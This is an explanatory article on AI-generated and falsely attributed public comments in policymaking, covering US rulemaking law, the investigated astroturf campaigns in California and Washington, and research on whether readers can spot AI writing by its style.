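# AI-generated contributions to public debate about AI safety and policy

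## How the public addresses AI policymakers, and what counts as AI-generated

People who want to influence government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) often send comments to agencies, answer consultations, write to legislators or argue on public websites. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone has been able to get help from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text on request. One person may use it to correct the grammar of a letter, another may have it write the whole letter, and a campaign can have it write thousands. The official or forum reader usually sees only the finished text and a name, and has to decide how much weight to give each.

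### Proposed rules and requests for information

In the United States, the most formal of these channels is notice and comment, the procedure by which federal agencies make binding rules. It comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, and the Supreme Court set out its steps in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015). The agency first publishes a proposed rule, usually in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then gives "interested persons" a chance to submit written data, views or arguments. It must consider the comments it receives and respond to the significant ones. The comments go into a docket, the official file of the proceeding, which for most agencies anyone can read on regulations.gov.

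Levin (2025) points out in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that section 553 itself requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require them to respond. The courts created that duty. For decades, judges treated an agency's silence on an important objection as evidence that the agency had not reasoned its way to the rule, and in *Perez* the Supreme Court recast the duty as a step in the procedure. An agency that ignores a serious argument therefore risks having a court set aside its rule.

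An agency's duty to respond depends on the content of comments, not their number. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read public comments in federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the APA does not require agencies to consider how many comments they received. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early days, goes further, arguing that the laws behind regulatory decisions generally do not call on agencies to weigh public opinion, or even allow them to. In principle, an agency may have to write pages in reply to one well-documented letter but may answer a hundred thousand postcards reading "no" with a single sentence.

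The federal government has sought much of its public input on AI through a weaker process, the request for information (RFI). The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, explains in its *Public Comment Toolkit* (2021) that agencies use RFIs to gather information broadly, sometimes with a future rule in mind. Because an RFI is not a proposed rule, the duty to respond under section 553, which governs rulemaking, does not apply. The agency may read the replies and take no further action.

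The largest AI example is the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House science office. The foundation made responses voluntary, limited them to 15 pages and asked each person or institution to send only one. It promised that comments would be "taken into consideration" but did not offer to reply to them. NITRD, the federal computing research office that handled the request, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The White House (2025) then said the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. That remark would be of little use to an agency defending a rule in court, but people have a reason to inflate the number of comments once officials treat it as a sign of public feeling.

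NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects the replies to a later request, made in April 2025, about the national AI research plan. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how to secure AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. In August the Food and Drug Administration announced a discussion paper to gather views on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Although the APA exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed one, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

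That exemption is one of several, and the government has been using them more freely. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists in which about 31% of final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 skipped notice and comment. It also describes how the health department dropped a policy, in place since 1971, of inviting comment in some cases where the law did not require it. These changes are not specific to AI rules, but they give the public fewer formal opportunities to comment.

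Agencies sometimes report back on an RFI, though they don't have to. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) records wide agreement that AI agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. The health department also summarized the responses to its AI request. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector wants the department to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies and help evaluate AI tools. These summaries show commenters that the agency read the responses, but the agency does not have to explain why it rejected a particular argument. Commenters on a proposed rule can expect that explanation if their argument is significant.

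The total number of comments can be misleading. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments on the NIST request, while the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counted a little over 80 substantive comments filed in March, the month of the deadline. The two counts cover different periods, and the second depends on a judgement about what is substantive, so the gap between them does not show how many comments were junk, let alone how many were AI-generated junk.

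Marcum and Paine found 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, an average of about 317 per docket. A few enormous dockets pull that average far above what a typical docket receives, so ten thousand responses to a request for information (RFI) is a lot.

Regulations.gov also has some obstacles to bulk filing. Brookings described a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) on the web form and a cap of 500 submissions an hour for organisations that file through software. People responded to the AI Action Plan request by email or post, not through that site.

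### Consultations, legislatures and forums

Governments elsewhere usually consult by publishing a discussion paper with questions and inviting submissions, as Britain did on copyright and AI in the winter of 2024–25. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) gives a fuller account of who took part in Australia. It sorts the respondents to the country's 2023 discussion paper on responsible AI and compares them with those in Colombia and the United States.

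Australia's industry department received 510 submissions and published 447. Individuals sent 36% of them, and most of the rest came from firms, research bodies, charities and trade associations. The department also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and several smaller roundtables. In the United States, individuals made up 74% of the 326 respondents to a 2024 request for comment on AI models whose parameters anyone can download, and about a third of those individuals gave no name. Colombia received 73 answers through a Google form, more than half of them from academics.

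Aaronson and Moreno complain that none of the three governments did much with what it heard. Small consultations are also vulnerable to fake comments, although discussion of the problem tends to focus on dockets with millions of entries. In Colombia's consultation, 74 invented replies would have outnumbered the replies it received.

Legislative committees take written testimony on bills, and some US state legislatures let residents register support or opposition through a web form. City councils and regional boards accept emails. The number of submissions matters more here than in rulemaking, since an elected politician may properly care how many constituents object to a proposal.

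People also argue about AI safety, the problem of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, on online forums. The main ones are LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Laboratory researchers, academics and amateurs post long essays there, and readers comment and vote posts up or down. No law requires anyone to answer a post. Writers compete for other members' attention, which is partly why moderators have made their own rules about AI writing.

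### How much of the writing the machine did

In ordinary speech, "AI-generated" covers a wide range of text. At the mild end, a woman writes a letter to her senator and asks a model to fix the spelling. In a heavier edit, the model might reorder her argument and rewrite most of the sentences. Both versions are AI-edited text, meaning that a person wrote it and a model revised it.

Suppose instead that she types five rough notes and the model turns them into a page. The page is AI-generated text because nearly all the wording is the model's, even though the points are hers. She could also supply almost nothing. A Brookings essay gives the example of a prompt asking for a comment to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in support of its proposed fireworks rule. A better prompt adds a reason, that fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets. In a similar test the essay reports,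 using a Department of Labor proposal, a bare request for several paragraphs of objection produced text comparable to a mass campaign letter, and asking for support instead quickly reversed the position.

A campaign can run that process at scale, using a model to write a different letter for each supporter. The most automated case is the autonomous agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes systems that people can deploy "with little to no human oversight". An agent with a general instruction to promote a cause could find an open docket, then write and file a comment that no one had specifically requested or read.

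There is no sharp line between a heavy edit and a draft from notes. Someone who gives an AI model 300 clumsy words and gets back 300 smooth ones might describe the result either way, and readers can't tell from the finished text which description is right. Lawmakers who want to regulate such text still have to draw a line. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Higgins of Louisiana, defines a computer-generated comment as one whose "substance" comes primarily from software.

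The bill's definition depends on who supplied a comment's substance rather than who chose its words. If a nurse dictates six observations about an AI tool on her ward and a model writes them up, the wording is AI-generated but the substance is hers, so the definition would seem not to count her comment as AI-generated. This approach has considerable merit, since the observations are the part an agency can use, but it is hard to apply. An official reading the comment cannot easily tell whether the observations came from the ward or from the model.

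### Who wrote the words, and who stands behind them

Arguments about AI-generated comments often run together two questions that have separate answers. One is who produced the words. The other is whether a real person agreed to send them. Either answer can go with either of the others:

| | A real person agreed to send it | No real person agreed to send it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the words** | A geologist writes and signs her own comment on a proposed rule | Someone files a stock letter in the name of a man who died seven years earlier |
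| **A language model wrote the words** | A parent asks ChatGPT for a letter backing a fireworks rule, approves it and sends it | A fraudster has a model write endless variations of one comment and files them under invented names |

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received a comment in the name of a dead man, Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the New York Attorney General's account of the comment, which urged the commission to repeal the net neutrality rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The comment need not have come from a language model. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) reports that most comments in that docket came from crude search-and-replace, with software swapping key words in and out of a base text written by a person. The same article covers an early warning in the journal *Technology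 Science* about machine-learning tools that could vary fake comments without limit.

The right-hand column includes two different wrongs, using a stolen name and inventing one. Both mislead the agency equally, but a stolen name also attributes a comment to a real person who may object to it. The 2017 docket had millions of each, according to the Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems*. Even when people consent, they may not know what they agreed to. Some people in that docket had given permission for comments in their names without realising it, and a supporter who clicks "send" on a campaign's letter may never have read it.

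Legally, whether the named person submitted a comment matters more than whether AI drafted it. Brookings notes that the APA requires only that the commenter be a "person", and a person can submit a comment that someone else or a model drafted. Even if an agency knew for certain that a model had written a letter, it would have no clear reason to discount it. AI-text detectors therefore address, at best, the less important question. A CAPTCHA doesn't establish who submitted the comment either, because it tests only whether a human is at the keyboard, and that human may be typing in Langsam's name. The House bill has the same gap, since it would have agencies verify, as far as possible, that "a human being" submitted each comment, but not that the person named on it did.

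### Three kinds of problem comment

The standard vocabulary comes from *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies how agencies work. Mass comments arrive in far greater numbers than an agency usually gets, for example thousands instead of a few dozen. The report focuses on mass comment campaigns, in which organisations get many people to send identical or nearly identical text. Computer-generated comments come from software rather than people. Fraudulent comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them. The report's preferred term for these is "malattributed", meaning falsely attributed.

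The first label concerns quantity, the second origin and the third identity, so a single comment can fit all three or just one. If 20,000 members of an environmental group knowingly sign the same letter, they have produced mass comments, but the other two labels do not apply. The false comment in Langsam's name would have been falsely attributed even if it had been the only comment in the docket.

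The middle category is the most outdated. In the 2021 report, it referred to comments from algorithms that removed the need for humans both to compose and to submit them, which is a fair description of a bot. The report's question about whether such comments come from an "interested person" made sense for bots. It does not fit the parent's fireworks letter, which software composed but an interested person requested, approved and sent.

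Language models also make the first category harder to identify. Agencies use software to group similar comments, so that staff can treat 20,000 copies of a letter as one argument. Brookings warns that if a model rewrites the letter for every signatory, the copies will no longer look alike, and staff may have to spend far more time finding out that they all make the same point. The House bill defines a mass comment as part of a large organised submission of "identical, or substantively identical" comments. The second phrase would still cover the rewritten letters if someone recognised that their substance was the same.

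*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article based on the report, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for regulation and found no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. But its interviews with agency staff took place in the summer and fall of 2020, before ChatGPT's release. Fake comments were less worrying then partly because, as Brookings explains, officials were looking for evidence, and comments that merely expressed a sentiment had little chance of misleading them. A language model can write a fake comment that appears to contain evidence.

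## Investigated campaigns that sent AI-generated comments to officials

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

American officials' concern about fake comments comes largely from one rulemaking. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules and received about 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. Its organisers paid marketing firms to sign up supporters, typically by offering gift cards or entries in prize draws. Most of the firms instead took names and addresses they already had and attached them to comments those people had never seen. A 19-year-old college student filed more than 7.7 million comments against repeal, using fake names and addresses generated by software.

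Investigators could sort through the comments because the text repeated. Many were exact copies, and others came from search-and-replace software that changed the words but kept the phrases in the same order. Anyone who compared a few hundred of these could work out the template and find every comment built on it. Investigators then contacted the people named on the comments and asked whether they had sent anything.

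When a language model writes each comment separately, investigators can't identify a campaign by looking for a shared template. The campaign still needs names to put on the comments. A model can invent these, as the student's software did, but it can't supply the consent of a real voter at a real address. Investigators can still phone the voters named and ask whether they agreed to the comments.

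Phone calls and emails of that kind provided much of the evidence in the 2025 and 2026 cases. News reports linked three campaigns to AI, two aimed at Californian air regulators and one at the Washington state legislature. None concerned AI policy. In all three, people said someone had used their names without permission. The evidence that a language model wrote any of the comments is much weaker.

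### More than 20,000 emails to the Southern California air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted on two rules meant to cut smog-forming emissions from household furnaces and water heaters. CalMatters (2025) reported that the proposal began as a mandate to phase out the polluting heaters, and that staff spent years scaling it back before the vote.

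The version that reached the board set sales targets instead. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers were to raise electric heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and to pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs. Manufacturers would probably have passed the fee on to people who bought gas appliances.

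Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. An ordinary agenda item gets fewer than ten comments. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times found that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that sells software for organising letter-writing campaigns and calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

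Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, whose subsidiary, the Southern California Gas Company, publicly opposed the rules. The connection is suggestive but doesn't establish who paid for the emails, and Klink did not answer when the newspaper asked.

The fullest account of the campaign is a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, from the people who ran it. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database of advocates. If so, it got roughly one message for every 25 people it contacted. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed a set number of messages and reached its target early in both rounds of the campaign. A contractor that has guaranteed a number has a reason to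 be careless about consent, as the marketing firms were in 2017. But the article is also an advertisement, so the people behind it had good reason to make the campaign sound large and effective.

### What the agency's check found

The agency's staff became suspicious before any reporter did. Takemura reports that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages had come from a single CiviClick address but were made to look as though different people had sent them. The shared address doesn't show whether the people named had approved the messages, because advocacy software often sends mail from its own servers on behalf of supporters who have agreed to it.

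The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the message and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency concluded that it could not judge the whole batch from so few answers.

Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to establish that 60% of the comments were fake. Even if the five people were a random sample of everyone named, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to about 95%, so anywhere from 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails could have been sent without consent. The five were almost certainly not a random sample. A person whose name has been stolen has a good reason to write back, while someone who clicked "send" months ago may well ignore an unexpected email from a government cybersecurity team.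 That would make the true share lower than the replies suggest. But if some of the addresses were invented, nobody was there to answer, and the true share would be higher.

The evidence that someone used names without consent consists of three people's statements. They are decent evidence that the problem was real, but very poor evidence of its size. Campaigners have sometimes claimed much more than three denials can support. For example, an opinion article carried by ArcaMax refers to a "flood of fake opposition".

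CiviClick has faced a similar complaint in North Carolina. Takemura notes that two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named had not sent them and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. This makes forgetfulness a less likely explanation for the three Californian denials, though this case also involves only a handful of people.

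### Whether AI wrote the emails

The evidence that AI wrote the comments is even weaker. The headline on the republished investigation calls them AI-generated, but the article says it is "not clear how AI was deployed in the campaign". The reporters' evidence was CiviClick's website, which advertised "artificial intelligence message assistance" for writing individual advocacy letters instead of form letters. CiviClick did not answer their questions before publication.

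Clevinger, the chief executive, has since told both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura's outlet, Canary Media, that CiviClick did not use AI tools in this campaign, while confirming that it offers clients AI that personalises messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that this denial was hard to believe. Clevinger and Plummer both have an interest in the answer. Examining the emails might help, since 20,000 different letters would fit Clevinger's account much less well than 20,000 copies of a few templates. Neither news report describes such an analysis.

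Someone appears to have sent at least some of these emails without the consent of the people named, but nobody has yet shown that a language model wrote any of them. The phrase "AI-generated comments" seems to have come from the marketing of the company, which sells AI-powered advocacy. That marketing is poor evidence that AI wrote any particular email.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

The board rejected the rules 7–5, then voted 7–4 to send them back to a committee. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the second vote was also to consider less stringent options.

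Klink told *Campaigns & Elections* that the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". People inside the agency, who unlike Klink had no commercial interest in saying so, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. The agency's spokeswoman could not say whether they had. CalMatters, reporting at the time of the vote, months before anyone publicly questioned the emails, attributed the decision mostly to concerns about affordability. Board members also doubted that the electric grid could carry the extra demand.

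The emails were one of several pressures on the board. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor for the region, warned the board that penalties on gas appliances would bring a legal challenge. The gas company and its allies had urged mayors to testify and pass resolutions against the rules. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed them. More than 200 people spoke at the hearing, many worried about the cost of refitting their homes.

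The agency received more than 30,000 written comments, according to CalMatters. Without the CiviClick emails, the total would be roughly 10,000, still a thousand times the normal number. Some of those may have come from other organised campaigns, on either side, but the rules would have been contentious even without CiviClick.

Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been decisive. But the emails contained the same complaint about cost that the mayors and the speakers at the hearing made. A board member who voted no because of the cost might have been persuaded by any of them, or by the staff's own figures. Nobody has found a way to separate these influences, and the members themselves may not know which one persuaded them.

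### Eighty-five letters in the Bay Area

The second Californian case is smaller and better documented. In November and December 2025, Lynda Hopkins, who chaired the board of the Bay Area's air district, received emails asking the district to study the social and economic effects of each new regulation before adopting it. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include oil companies, ran the campaign through an offshoot called the Common Sense Coalition. The campaign used software from a company called Speak4.

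The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog that follows the fossil-fuel and utility industries, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request and passed them to the San Francisco Chronicle, which published its findings on March 12, 2026. Caltrain's *Correspondence as of March 13, 2026* (2026) includes the article because a passenger emailed it to the railway's board that same day, pointing out that Caltrain belonged to the Bay Area Council and asking it to object.

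Chronicle reporter Jennifer Gollan interviewed ten people named as senders who said they had neither sent the emails nor agreed to the use of their names. One was Anthony Clewis, a 48-year-old Navy veteran from San Pablo, whose supposed email called for a "more robust socio-economic impact study". Clewis told the newspaper, "This was forged." Ten out of 85 is about 12%, which is best read as a minimum because the article does not specify how many of the other 75 people the newspaper reached.

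Rufus Jeffris, the Bay Area Council's spokesman, denied that the council or Speak4 had submitted letters for anyone. He said the only way to start a letter was for a person to enter a name, an email address and a zip code and press "send". His account and what the ten residents said could both be true, because entering those details does not establish that the person typing is the person named. Anyone with a list of local residents could have filled in the form. That is only one possibility, and the Chronicle could not determine how the disputed names got into the emails.

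Speak4 advertises "AI-powered custom letters", but the Chronicle found that all 85 emails followed one of five templates. The most common template accounted for 29 emails and the least common for eight. Jeffris said that Speak4 had used no AI in the campaign. The templates partly support this, since they show that nobody had a model write a different letter for each person. A model could have drafted the five originals, but anyone in the council's office could easily have written them too, so the campaign required no technology that was unavailable in 2017.

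Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) calls the effort an "AI-powered astroturf campaign". Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. That charge is fair to investigate, and the ten denials make it serious. "AI-powered" describes the product Speak4 sells, not anything the Chronicle found in these emails. California lawmakers have since asked the state's attorney general to look into the South Coast emails, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

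The emails also asked for something the district largely did already. State law requires a socio-economic analysis when the board adopts or changes a regulation, and the district has carried these out for at least a decade. When the Chronicle's article appeared, staff were drafting a policy to formalise the practice. The board would vote on it in September at the earliest, so it had not yet made a decision that the emails could have influenced.

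### Sign-ins against Washington's tax on millionaires

Most of the disputed submissions in Washington state were "pro" or "con" sign-ins on bills rather than letters. Residents can sign in through an online form when a committee of the state legislature considers a bill, and the legislature tallies the results. The Spokesman-Review reports that the form asks for a name, an address, contact details and a position, that written testimony is optional, and that nothing appears to check whether the information is accurate.

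In February 2026 the legislature was considering Senate Bill 6346, a 9.9% income tax on millionaires. Nearly 62,000 people signed in against it before a Senate committee hearing, already a record. Before the House Finance Committee's hearing on February 24, there were more than 100,000 sign-ins against it. Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* credits "an effective grassroots call to action", and Republican lawmakers repeatedly cited the totals as proof that the public disliked the bill.

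Then supporters of the tax began finding their names on the list of opponents. One was Senator Victoria Hunt, a sponsor of the bill. Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say "CON" List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* also names a former congressman, Derek Kilmer, and two union leaders, and claims more than 100 confirmed false sign-ins. The group campaigns for the tax, so its total is an accusation from one side. The individual cases are more solid, because the people named can say whether they oppose the tax.

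GeekWire reported the same group's allegation that tens of thousands of sign-ins used duplicate names. Representative April Berg, the Democrat who chairs the finance committee, lent support to the allegation in Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026). She said that a first look at the committee's records had found potentially tens of thousands of instances of "fraudulent or duplicate data". Her party was behind the tax, but her statement drew on the sign-in records. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reported that lawmakers from both parties were concerned and gave a figure of more than 19,000 fake sign-ins.

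"Fraudulent or duplicate" entries can include some that impersonate nobody, such as a second sign-in by someone whose page froze, or sign-ins by two people with the same name. Even if all 19,000 were fraudulent, more than 80,000 con sign-ins would remain, well above the record from earlier in the month, though that record is a weak comparison because it came from the same kind of form. The false entries made the tally less reliable as evidence of public opinion, but they don't show that the opposition was imaginary.

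They also don't show who was responsible. Anyone with a web browser could have typed in Hunt's name, including a prankster or someone who wanted the opposition to look dishonest. A campaign trying to avoid notice would have had reason to leave out the bill's sponsor.

In *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, a report for the state politics outlet Pluribus News, Wilson (2026) describes this as apparently the first such campaign driven by an AI-backed system. That may be right, but the false names are not evidence for it. A sign-in needs only a name, an address and a choice between two words, so a short script and a spreadsheet could produce 100,000 of them. A language model would add very little unless the campaign also wanted written testimony.

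### No proven case in an AI docket

As of December 2026, no newspaper, agency or AI company has published evidence that a campaign filed large numbers of AI-generated or falsely attributed comments in a government proceeding about AI. Anyone who says that fake comments have already distorted AI policy is extrapolating from cases involving air quality and taxes.

Similar campaigns could plausibly target AI policy. The agencies in both Californian cases accepted comments by email, and so did the White House when it requested views on its AI Action Plan. Washington State's legislature uses a general sign-in form, so positions on an AI bill would be tallied without verification, as they were for the tax. Companies have a great deal of money at stake in state AI bills, the fight over whether federal law should override them, and local hearings on data centres, and they could hire the same consultants.

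The size of these campaigns is less reassuring when compared with the number of responses to AI consultations. A campaign as large as Southern California's would have produced about twice the 10,068 responses published for the AI Action Plan, and somebody would probably have noticed. The Bay Area's 85 letters would have been much easier to miss, though they would have made up about a tenth of the roughly 930 comments on NIST's request about AI agents.

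AI can also increase the number of objections without using false names. Planning Magazine describes an AI-powered service in Britain that lets a resident register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. The resident has agreed to this, at least in general terms, so it would be hard to call the objections fake. A similar service for AI policy could file one person's objection in every open docket, and the filings would pass a check like the South Coast agency's because the person would confirm having sent them.

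The cases that reporters have uncovered so far are a poor guide to how common such campaigns are, in AI policy or anywhere else, because these campaigns were clumsy. Klink boasted about the Southern California campaign in a trade magazine. The Bay Area emails used only five templates, and they came out because a watchdog that already followed the fossil-fuel industry asked for them. In Washington, somebody registered a senator as an opponent of the senator's own bill. A careful operator who had a model write a few hundred different letters, and put invented names on them, would have left no template to find and no angry resident to interview.

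The lack of a proven AI case is less reassuring because nobody has looked hard for one. The government has published the responses for the AI Action Plan, so checking them would not require a records request. But someone would have to track down a few hundred of the people named, ask whether they sent the comments, and get more than five replies.

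## Whether readers can recognise AI-generated text by its style

An official who gets a letter that matches no template, and who doesn't phone the person named on it, has little except its style to judge whether AI wrote it. Most of the many readers who think they can tell from style alone are wrong, though a minority are very good at it.

### The tells people look for

A stylistic tell is a feature of wording, punctuation or layout that readers take as a sign of AI authorship. The best known is the em dash. Readers also notice adjectives and examples in groups of three, and sentences that reject one description to offer another ("this is not a technical question, it is a democratic one"). Layout tells include bulleted lists in which every item opens with a bold heading and a colon, and paragraphs of similar length. Some words are also tells, and some readers will stop reading a comment that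 calls oversight "crucial" in an "evolving landscape".

The fullest list of signs of AI writing is a Wikipedia advice page, which volunteers maintain to help find chatbot text in the encyclopedia. They warn that the list describes text on Wikipedia and that some signs may mean nothing elsewhere. Text with these signs may still be human, because models learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's editors. The volunteers advise readers not to trust their judgement too much, and not to rely on detection software alone. They also ask people not to simply remove the signs, because the signs only point to more serious problems in the text, which are harder to find once the signs are gone.

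### Where models get these habits

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. The Wikipedia volunteers argue that this pushes it towards statements that would fit almost any subject. In their example, the inventor of a train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". Developers then have human raters compare the model's answers, and train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If raters slightly favour confident, well-organised answers, the model can end up writing that way almost all the time.

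*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes a more specific explanation for why models use em dashes. Models train on a lot of text formatted in Markdown, which uses simple symbols for headings and lists, and dashes often separate the items. Freeburg thinks models learn from this to mark boundaries with dashes. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullets but keeps the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Raters who like crisp writing also reinforce its use.

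Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to avoid formatting. The instruction removed almost all the headings, bullets and bold text, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 10.62 without the instruction. Meta's Llama models used none.

The part about ratings has better support than the part about Markdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes, so later training can clearly change the rate. But Freeburg measured a Llama model before such training and found only 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.23 in eight published human essays. That is an odd result if Markdown had already made the model prone to using dashes.

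### Tells go out of date

Because these habits depend on how a company trained a particular model, they can disappear with the next model. ChatGPT overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, but the word had become much rarer by 2025. The Wikipedia volunteers keep a separate word list for each period. For text from mid-2026 onwards, they list "practical", "prioritize", "leverage", "challenge" and "clearer", as well as shorter sentences and many more full stops and commas.

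What readers infer from em dashes has also changed. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked skilled readers to explain how they recognised AI-generated articles. Those readers took dashes as a sign of a human author, because the models of the time wrote tidy sentences without them. By that October, Wikipedia volunteers were reassuring people that "no one is taking your em-dashes away", as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). Treating dashes as a sign of either a human or an AI author is now out of date.

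People also begin to sound more like language models. The Wikipedia volunteers cite research that found the influence of language models in conversational podcasts as early as 2024, and later work on word choice with similar findings. They describe the change as slow and uneven. It is probably more even among people who work on AI policy, many of whom read model output all day.

### What one tell is worth

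A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a tell points to AI. If a tell appears in 60% of the AI-generated comments in a hypothetical docket and 20% of the human ones, the ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Finding the tell in a comment therefore triples the odds that AI wrote it.

The probability that a comment with the tell is AI-generated still depends on the base rate, the share of all comments that are AI-generated. If that share is 10%, a docket of 1,000 comments contains 100 AI-generated comments, 60 of which have the tell, and 900 human comments, 180 of which have it. A comment with the tell therefore has a 25% probability of being AI-generated, and an official who threw out every such comment would discard three human comments for each AI-generated one.

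Combining several tells usually provides weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would suggest, because tells tend to occur together. Three tells with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 27, raising that 25% to 75%, only if they occurred independently of one another among both the AI-generated comments and the human ones. Someone who formats a comment as a briefing paper will tend to use bold headings, bullets and capitalised section titles together, and so will a model.

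Suppose that bold headings and bullets each appear in 60% of AI-generated comments and 20% of human ones, and that 54% of AI-generated comments and 18% of human ones have both. Each feature is three times as common in AI-generated comments, and so is the pair. Once a reader has noticed the headings, the bullets therefore give no further evidence that a comment is AI-generated.

A cluster of features can also be stronger evidence than its parts suggest. If only 2% of human comments had both features, the ratio for the pair would be 27. The Wikipedia volunteers similarly treat one or two suspect words as possible coincidence, but a large number as one of the best available signs of AI-generated text. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia whose editors have seen thousands of examples. For policy comments, someone would first have to count how often human commenters produce the same cluster,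 and there is no good reason to assume the rate is 2%.

Freeburg's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the evidence from a dash depends on which human writer is used for comparison. If dashes fell at random, a 100-word comment from GPT-4.1 would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one. At the average rate in the eight human essays, the chance would be about 28%, so a comment from GPT-4.1 would be 2.4 times as likely to contain a dash. But those essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words. The ratio is about 20 for the essay with the lowest rate and 0.8 for the one with the highest, in which case a dash would be slight evidence against AI authorship.

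Legal and policy professionals write more like language models than most people do. They put recommendations in bulleted lists with bold headings because officials find them easier to read. They group items in threes, as the Administrative Procedure Act does with "data, views, or arguments". It is hard to write a page about AI regulation without using "challenge" or "prioritize". If a tell appeared in 60% of AI-generated comments and 45% of those by professionals, the ratio would fall to 1.33, and the 10% starting probability would rise only to about 13%. Readers of an AI safety forum have called one lawyer's post LLM writing.

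### Tests in which readers knew to look

In the best-known early study, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people a total of 7,600 short self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. People had written some, and language models from before ChatGPT had generated the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

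The participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, because they shared some mistaken ideas about AI writing. They tended to attribute grammatical mistakes and long words to AI, though both were more common in human text. They also took stories about family as a sign of a human author, though these were equally common in AI and human text.

The text did contain useful clues. When the researchers asked separate readers only whether a description was repetitive or nonsensical, the answers would have identified the source 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues then used readers' mistaken beliefs about AI writing to select AI-generated descriptions that people would trust. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions that people had written.

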